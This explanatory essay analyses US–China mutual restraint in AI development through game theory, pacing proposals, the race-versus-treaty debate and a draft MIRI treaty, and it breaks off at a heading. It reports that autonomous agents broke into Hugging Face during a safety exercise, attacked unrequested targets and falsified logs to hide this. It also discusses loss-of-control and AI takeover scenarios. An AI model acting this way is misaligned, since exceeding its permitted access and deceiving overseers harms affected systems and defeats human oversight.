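# Mutual restraint between the United States and China in AI development: incentives, credibility and signals

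## The rivalry and the terms of the argument

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see the technology as a strategic advantage. Mutual restraint means that each state chooses to limit how fast it develops AI, which capabilities it builds, or how it uses them against the other. Supporters of restraint fear that an open race could end in war, or in systems that nobody controls. Sceptics doubt that the rival would keep its side of the bargain. Much of the disagreement draws on ideas that scholars of arms races developed decades before anyone applied them to AI.

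In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI decide what to build and when. The federal government influences them as a customer and a possible regulator, and it controls exports of advanced chips. In China, companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu build the leading models, but the party-state steers them. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the party-state has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington had approved for sale, to push companies towards domestic hardware. A rival may not distinguish between company and state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of US state power.

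Mutual restraint became a pressing question in 2026 because AI systems began to cause incidents their makers had not intended. In July, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Later that month Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents.

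### Four things called restraint

People who argue about restraint often mean different things by it. The most widely discussed form is pacing, the current US term for slowing development to deliberately delay the date at which anyone builds AI systems above a given capability. A government could do this by limiting the use of AI to automate AI research, or by limiting compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates such limits from rules that only make companies wait longer before releasing finished models to the public. Companies under a release delay keep improving their models in private, so capabilities grow as fast as before.

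A state could instead develop most AI at full speed and leave certain capabilities unbuilt. The usual candidate is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (US officials have used "super intelligence" more loosely since September 2026, when the White House adopted it in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.) In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, favour a treaty of similar scope. They think that arms control for AI in general would fail, because the civilian and military uses of general-purpose systems look nearly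 alike and both will be everywhere.

Patell and Guest use "restraint" in another sense, to mean a decision not to threaten another state's survival, even when AI would make doing so easy. They call such a threat "trampling". This kind of restraint does not limit speed or capability. The United States could build superintelligence as fast as possible and still practise it, provided it then left China's sovereignty alone and had persuaded Beijing beforehand that it would. They present the policy as self-interest, because a China that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it, and such a war would badly harm the United States even if it won.

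The last meaning of restraint is not attacking the other side's AI programme. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Katzke and Futerman mention cyber operations and conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, and they do not rule out tactical nuclear weapons. The burden of this restraint falls mostly on the trailing state, which has the most to fear from the other's success, while the burden of not trampling falls on the leader. The two kinds of restraint depend on each other, because a trailing state can more easily tolerate the leader's programme if it expects to survive the leader's victory.

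A person can consistently want one of these and reject the rest. All four also differ from holding the rival back, though policies often combine the two. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule that took effect in November 2026 and covers overseas data centres supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it places no requirements on American ones. Amodei's own plan combines pacing at home with keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible. For *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese experts for the state-run newspaper Global Times. They saw little difference between the American advocates of slowing and their opponents, and said both wanted to contain China.

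### Being overtaken

The standard worry about slowing down alone is leapfrogging, which means overtaking a rival in one jump, for instance while the rival is holding back. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

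How much that would matter depends on what a lead is worth. The United States had the same argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US had a wide enough margin of safety to be in no danger even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the weapon first.

The extreme case for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could get its way against every rival and keep that position. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a decisive military advantage, set out two conditions. First, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because if the gains came gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects or see the danger in time to interfere. Second, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that the victim could no longer threaten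 a devastating reply.

Nobody knows whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that it could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite opposing views. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate such attempts, even by a superintelligence, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Patell and Guest are also doubtful, but they add that a government might act on the fear of a decisive advantage whether or not one is technically possible. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about fear of a first strike, which could make states quick to launch their weapons in a crisis even if the fear had no basis.

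### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis made famous a general explanation for this kind of fear. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each must look after its own safety. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. His main example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies.

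The dilemma gets worse when governments do not understand it. A state that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that felt targeted by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Jervis also warns of the reverse mistake. In the 1930s British leaders, thinking of how the First World War began, treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, and their patience helped to ruin Europe. A government can therefore know about the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is frightened or aggressive.

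AI seems likely to make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same facts may disagree about who is ahead and by how much. It is also hard to tell from outside a data centre whether its owner means to use it for medicine or for war.

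### Two games with the same choices

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers a simple way to examine whether restraint can last. Suppose that the United States and China each either restrain or race, and that invented numbers represent how much each government values the outcomes. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. A state that restrains while the other races gets 0. The value of racing while the other restrains is not yet specified.

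Let racing alone pay 5. In each cell the US payoff comes first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same holds for China, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 4. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because the United States would race for the higher payoff even if it were certain that China would show restraint.

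Now let racing alone pay 3, and leave everything else as it was.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China races, the United States still does better to race. If China restrains, it now does better to restrain, since 4 is more than 3. The right choice depends on what China will do. Write *p* for the chance that China restrains:

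- Restraining is worth 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 on average.

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds. If *p* is one half, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the United States races. If *p* is 80 percent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

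This second game is the trust dilemma, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after a story from Rousseau. In the story, hunters eat well if they all keep to their posts and trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable outcomes. Two states that both prefer restraint can remain stuck in a race because neither gains by stopping alone.

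The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. Jervis thought that the harm a state suffers when it is exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If a state that restrained alone could notice in time and catch up, so that it got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. Lowering the payoff of a joint race from 2 each to 1 each has the same effect. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a wider spread of payoffs: 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, if the entries in their table are read in the order their description requires. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the chance that the rival restrains exceeds one ninth. They conclude that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still suffice. That follows if joint restraint is worth so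 much more than a race, which their opponents dispute.

### Which game is it?

Much of the dispute over US–China restraint is about whether racing alone is worth more or less than restraining together. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who believes this, and expects the winner to stay in control of its AI, will value racing alone at 5 or higher. Someone who expects the country racing alone to lose control of its AI, or to be attacked before it finishes, will value it at 3 or lower. Katzke and Futerman argue that the potential gain and the danger increase together, because a system able to overpower the armies of great powers would also be the worst possible system to lose control of.

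A state could rationally race towards something it fears. Suppose Washington thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. Suppose it also thinks that if the United States does not build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and considers that outcome equally disastrous. Building then looks safer. But the 20 percent is a guess about China's conduct, and if an agreement reduced it to 5 percent, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

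Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the question in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. When governments rate the harm low and the two states are nearly level, both race. When they rate it very high, both pause whatever the other does. (The invented payoffs behave the same way. If racing alone is worth 3, restraint becomes best in every case once a joint race is worth less than 0.) The trust dilemma holds in a region between these extremes, and a joint pause becomes stable at a lower level of harm when the winner stands to gain less over the loser.

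Their model also has a lopsided outcome that the two tables leave out, in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause while the laggard sees a chance to leapfrog and races. Differences between the two states also matter in the simple games. If racing alone is worth 3 to the United States but 5 to China, China will race in any case, and the United States, foreseeing this, will race too. Restraint therefore fails even if only one state has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Since neither government can observe the other's payoffs, even a suspicion that the other state has such payoffs lowers *p*.

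Jervis notes that cooperation becomes reasonable when the same states expect to face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known end, because a state that cheats once gives up the gains of later rounds. For the same reason, he recommends breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side risks little at each step. This approach would fail if one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, because it would then have little need for the other's cooperation.

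### Promises and checks

A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe will be kept. In game theory, the reason has to be that keeping the promise will still serve the promiser's interests when the time comes. Jervis doubts that leaders can ever fully bind themselves, let alone their successors.

Cheap talk consists of statements that a state can make without giving anything up, so they prove little. In both games, a state that means to race gains if its rival restrains itself (a payoff of 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3 instead of 2 in the trust dilemma). It would therefore profess restraint just as a sincere state would, so governments look for signals that require a sacrifice.

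Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman observe that it makes cheating visible, which gives each state grounds for a higher estimate of *p* without changing the payoffs. Jervis thought that inspection could meet much of a state's need for protection by warning of danger, although even a perfect system could not rule out the other side turning aggressive later.

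## The view that the rival will not hold back, so the leader must stay ahead

Many American officials and AI executives expect China to race whatever the United States does. In the terms of the two games, they think Beijing's payoff from racing alone is 5, so American restraint would only give China the lead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave Congress advice of this kind almost two years before Amodei called for a slowdown. Its *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking.

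People who hold this view disagree about whether US companies should slow down. President Trump and his officials conclude that they should not, while Amodei concludes that they should, but by no more than their lead allows. Both positions depend on the assumptions that a lead in advanced AI could become military dominance, that Beijing would use an American pause to overtake, and that nobody could reliably check whether China had kept a promise to stop.

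### Why a lead might matter so much

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes the fullest case that a lead could become dominance. He expects AI soon to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and imagines a state with 100 million such geniuses. It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, and still have more than half left for everything else. He compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

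Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, adds that such advantages would reach the battlefield quickly, because a state could use a model's new skill in targeting or hacking within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and chains them into attacks. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese state would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also fears for people under authoritarian governments, because repression has so far required human enforcers and AI may remove that need.

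As evidence of Beijing's intentions, the company cites the tens of billions of dollars the state has put into AI and chips, and Chinese military strategists who see AI as the way to catch up with and then surpass US forces. This is good evidence that China wants to lead, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the United States held back, because a state in a trust dilemma would also spend heavily while its rival was racing.

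Promises are hard to check, which makes the other two worries worse. If China secretly kept training models during a joint pause, Washington might find out only when a new model appeared, and by then a lead measured in months could be gone.

### Refusing to slow down

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. Two days later Trump described such efforts as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", in a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

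Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives another reason to keep the lead, which is that it strengthens the United States in negotiations. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that during the Beijing summit in May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it explained why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails. The two delegations were then discussing how to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Rejecting a slowdown is therefore compatible with talking to China.

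This version has the advantage of simplicity, since it requires no estimate of the size of the lead and no trust in Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump for putting victory first. But Sacks's line covers only the months lost to a slowdown and omits what companies could do in those months to make their systems safer, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks the winner might lose control of its own AI.

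### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tries to weigh both dangers. His argument runs as follows:

1. Since about the summer of 2026 AI has improved much faster, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
2. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
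3. Extra time has become useful. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but today's models are not. With even a year or two more before AI reaches critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.
4. Companies should therefore improve their models more slowly, though they need not stop training them.
5. A Chinese lead would nevertheless be a grave danger. In a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would neglect the safety problems that US companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.
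6. Democracies can therefore slow only by the amount of their lead, and they should protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

To carry this out, Amodei wants companies to admit independent evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as they can verify it.

To illustrate the limit in the last step, suppose US companies lead by 8 months and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so the two sides draw level after 16 months. In that time US companies have made 8 months' worth of progress, so they have delayed their most powerful systems by 8 months. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 32 months, but the total delay is still 8 months. However gradually they slow down, they cannot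 gain more time than the length of their lead unless China slows too.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he says US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Using up the whole lead would gain a year at most and leave the two countries level. His plan therefore depends on the chip controls, because it needs a longer lead than the United States now has.

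In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By then, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he described. It also waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

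Some critics doubt that the head of a leading AI company should design the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position would benefit the company in the lead, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Those interests are a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

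### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, four months before Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic explained what it wanted from a lead. Its two scenarios for 2028 differ mainly in what American policymakers do in 2026.

In the scenario Anthropic prefers, the United States stops chip smuggling and China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. It also makes it harder to train AI models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When US companies make a major advance in 2028, China cannot match it until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. Most of the world relies on American AI, and Washington can use its position to press Beijing to cooperate.

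In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys AI across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, which tips the balance of power in China's favour even though its models are slightly worse. Chinese hackers gain access to critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

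Anthropic argues that a close race would also be bad for safety. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the developers catching up would be the less careful ones. It cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

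Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, which conflicts with Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Its two scenarios leave out the important possibilities that an American company loses control of its AI and that China responds to falling behind by using force.

### Whether companies spend a lead on safety

A country with a lead has room to be cautious, but it still has to choose to be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They are less sure about using the lead to slow down, because they doubt that the benefits of pacing clearly outweigh the harm that badly designed regulation could do.

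However, a lead over China is national, but each company decides how fast to go. US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that spent half a year on safety could stay ahead of China and still fall behind its American competitors. In the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four new frontier models in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker. This suggests that a national lead does little by itself to make companies more careful.

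Amodei proposes that companies coordinate. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need the government's support. His plan therefore depends on an administration whose president has described slowing down as a conspiracy.

Amodei also believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, because they have to match it to attract staff. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company which races to superintelligence to set a good example also gives others a reason to race. He also considers the example inadequate, and notes that Amodei himself accepts that a company can set one from second place, though Amodei thinks this works less well.

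### Whether slowing at home also slows China

Sacks assumes that China would keep moving at the same speed if the United States slowed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, disputes this. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. If American progress slows, they have less to copy and less worth stealing.

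The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States currently leads China by 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It would welcome Chinese regulation in return for a US slowdown, but argues that the United States should slow down even without it. If China came close to taking the lead, US companies could speed up again.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind US models and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not benefit from following US companies. Besides copying outputs, a company that trails by a few months can buy the same training data for much less once it is no longer new. ChinaTalk expects limits on US companies' computing power to shrink the US lead but not eliminate it, while longer waits before public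 release would probably leave the true gap unchanged.

In the earlier example, US companies with an 8-month lead slowed to half speed and gained 8 months. If China also slowed, to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 32 months and the delay would double to 16 months. A small reduction in China's speed therefore greatly increases how long the United States can delay. Nobody has observed how much a US slowdown would slow China, because American companies have never slowed down for long enough. Estimates are based on how much China gains from copying now.

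They also fit awkwardly with Amodei's plan to keep China from copying at all. If chip controls and defences against distillation work, Chinese companies will fall further behind but depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. Preventing copying and slowing down may both still be worthwhile, but their benefits can't simply be added together, because both come from China's dependence on American models.

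The risk of theft also weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project points out that US companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if a company hurried to build superhuman AI, China might soon steal it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

The project gives illustrative figures for how much safer an extra year or so would make AI development. In its example, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation might lower that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China, but 40 percent is still an enormous risk. The project prefers an international agreement because it could add years or even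 decades, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone.

### What safety rules cost

People often raise the same objection to much milder rules, whose cost is easier to estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates it in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report serious problems and protect whistleblowers.

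He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He guesses that a large company might pay $25 million for the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a future model. People in AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the share to about 1 percent, and he allows another 1 percent for stricter rules later. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a 2 percent cost would reduce that lead to about 9.8 times.

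Measured in time, the loss is tiny. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a drop from a 10-fold to a 9.8-fold advantage would shorten that lead by three to six days. He compares this with proposals to sell China advanced American chips, which could cut the advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Alexander finds it inconsistent to support those sales while opposing safety laws for fear of losing ground to China.

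He wrote his estimate before the current proposals, and it does not cover pacing. Halving the compute that US companies use for development would set them back roughly four to seven months on the same conversion, a large part of the present lead. The AI Futures Project suggests going much further and reserving 70 percent of a company's compute for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The fear of losing to China is therefore a poor argument against testing and disclosure, but a serious one against the measures Amodei and the AI Futures Project have in mind.

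### From better models to military dominance

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in models would become domination. A country might have the best model on a mathematics test and still be behind in robotics or cyber defence. It would also still have to mine minerals, build drones and train soldiers to use them. He asks what one side could do to the other that it could not do before, and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) supports part of this objection, finding that the United States leads in software and commercial AI while China leads in physical AI.

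In his June essay, Amodei gives the partial reply that the geniuses in the data centre would work on the drones and factories too. But his comparison with medieval swordsmen assumes a gap of three years, several times larger than the present one, and factories take time to build even with brilliant designers. The argument is stronger for cyber attacks, which need no factories. If one side had a model that found flaws faster than the other could repair them, a lead of a few months might let it do serious damage.

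China's strength in manufacturing might mean that an American lead in models brings less military power than Amodei expects. It would also make a Chinese lead more dangerous, since China could combine better models with the factories it already has.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while expecting AI in Chinese hands to obey the Chinese state. This criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei's passage on China says that Chinese projects would face the same safety problems, and it considers military domination only if they solved them. But American projects could also fail to solve these problems, so a lead would protect Americans only if their own companies had learned to control AI.

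Finally, a large lead could provoke the conflict that its supporters hope to avoid. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. But Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought US companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, before the advantage became permanent. Amodei offers countries outside his proposed coalition of democracies a way to join, and hopes the whole world eventually will. Members would share chips and AI's benefits, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression. The Chinese Communist Party, which by Anthropic's account already uses AI to censor and control its citizens, would have to change how it governs in order to join.

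## The view that both states would be safer stopping together

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the advocates of racing without trying to prove them. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that a government which believes both should fear the race even if it expects to win, because the winner could still face a great-power war, lose control of its AI, or see a few people seize power at home. Two governments that understood this would be in a trust dilemma, in which each would give up the race if it had good enough evidence that the other had done the same.

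### What could go wrong for the winner

A China that expected an American superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack the project before the Americans finished it. It would risk retaliation, but it might judge that a limited strike on data centres would stay limited, and prefer that risk to lasting subjection. Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States could race without provoking such an attack, and find no good way:

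- Beijing might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- Washington might keep the project secret. But the buildings, the electricity use and the supply chains would be very hard to hide.
- Beijing might hold off because it thought it could win. But it would think so only in a close race, which would leave the United States no spare months for safety.

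Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the United States can't keep the lead it has funded. If they can't, Beijing has one less alternative to using force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That is weak evidence of how real leaders would act, since the players' decisions don't put lives at risk.

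If AI can give one state a decisive advantage, there is also a danger of losing control of it, because such an advantage probably requires AI to improve very fast. Fast improvement leaves researchers less time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on a weaker model may fail on a far more capable one. A race makes this worse by pushing governments to move people and computing power away from safety research.

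If the system stayed under control, whoever controlled it, perhaps one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States as over China. That would make a coup much easier. The government would also have built the system quickly and in secret, so the public would have had no say in it. This is a problem for Amodei's argument that democracies should lead, which rests partly on protecting democracy.

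### How beliefs about risk change the game

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone paid 5 and joint restraint paid 4. Suppose that racing alone pays 5 only if the winner keeps control of its AI, and that losing control is worth minus 5. If *r* is the chance of losing control, the expected value of racing alone is:

5 × (1 − *r*) − 5 × *r* = 5 − 10*r*

The value of racing alone falls below 4 once *r* exceeds 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent values racing alone at 4.5, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts it at 20 percent values racing alone at 3, as in the trust dilemma. Two governments could therefore be in different games even if they disagreed only about the risk.

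Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the chance lower. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. None of these figures measures the risk to a single state racing alone, but they suggest that informed people could disagree about which game the two countries are in.

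The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the threshold depends on how bad a government thinks losing control would be. The value of minus 5 is invented. At minus 20, the threshold would drop to 4 percent, and at minus 1 it would rise to about 17 percent. The calculation also leaves out a good deal, including war and a seizure of power at home. If those would be about as bad as losing control, their probabilities count towards the same 10 percent.

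The calculation also leaves out the danger to the state that holds back. An uncontrolled superintelligence would not stay in the country that built it. If the risk of losing control is 20 percent whether one state races or both do, restraining alone is worth minus 1 instead of 0, and a joint race is worth 0.6 to each side instead of 2. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, because holding back doesn't remove the danger. Restraint becomes the better choice only when the chance that the rival restrains is above about 62 percent, only slightly below the two thirds in the original trust dilemma. Fear of losing control can therefore make both governments want an agreement without making either willing to stop alone.

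Finally, the calculation treats joint restraint as perfectly safe and permanent. Nobody who has drafted an actual agreement claims that.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues are on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff think that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft treaty would postpone superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, and could later admit other powerful states to the council. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly.

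The main limits apply to training, and the draft measures them in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations that the chips perform:

| Computing used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The upper limit is strict enough that companies could not use the same methods to train models like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI. Because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to check. The coalition would track chips, interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. It could use sanctions and visa bans against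 countries that refused to comply, and it would disrupt their projects if necessary.

A joint pause appeals to Washington because it offers time that the United States can't get any other way. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A global halt could last as long as the safety research needed.

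The authors admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. Both countries would also forgo useful AI, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose losses on industry and investors. Some ways of running the treaty could help authoritarian governments. China would get an equal seat on the council and an end to a race in which it is behind. The draft also protects each government's right to use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's findings.

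Scher and colleagues think these drawbacks are worth accepting because a 10 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. Nuclear power regulators, for instance, impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong argument against someone who accepts the 10 percent estimate and still wants to race, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand or that a treaty would leave most of it in place.

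The draft also shows how hard it is to stop superintelligence without restricting ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about a treaty because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, and because no economy would yet depend on it. But nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set their limit low enough to cover commercial models. That makes the treaty safer if countries comply, but it gives many more companies a reason to oppose it from the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. They want a text ready for when it does, and they describe stages by which governments could build up to the treaty.

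### Plan A

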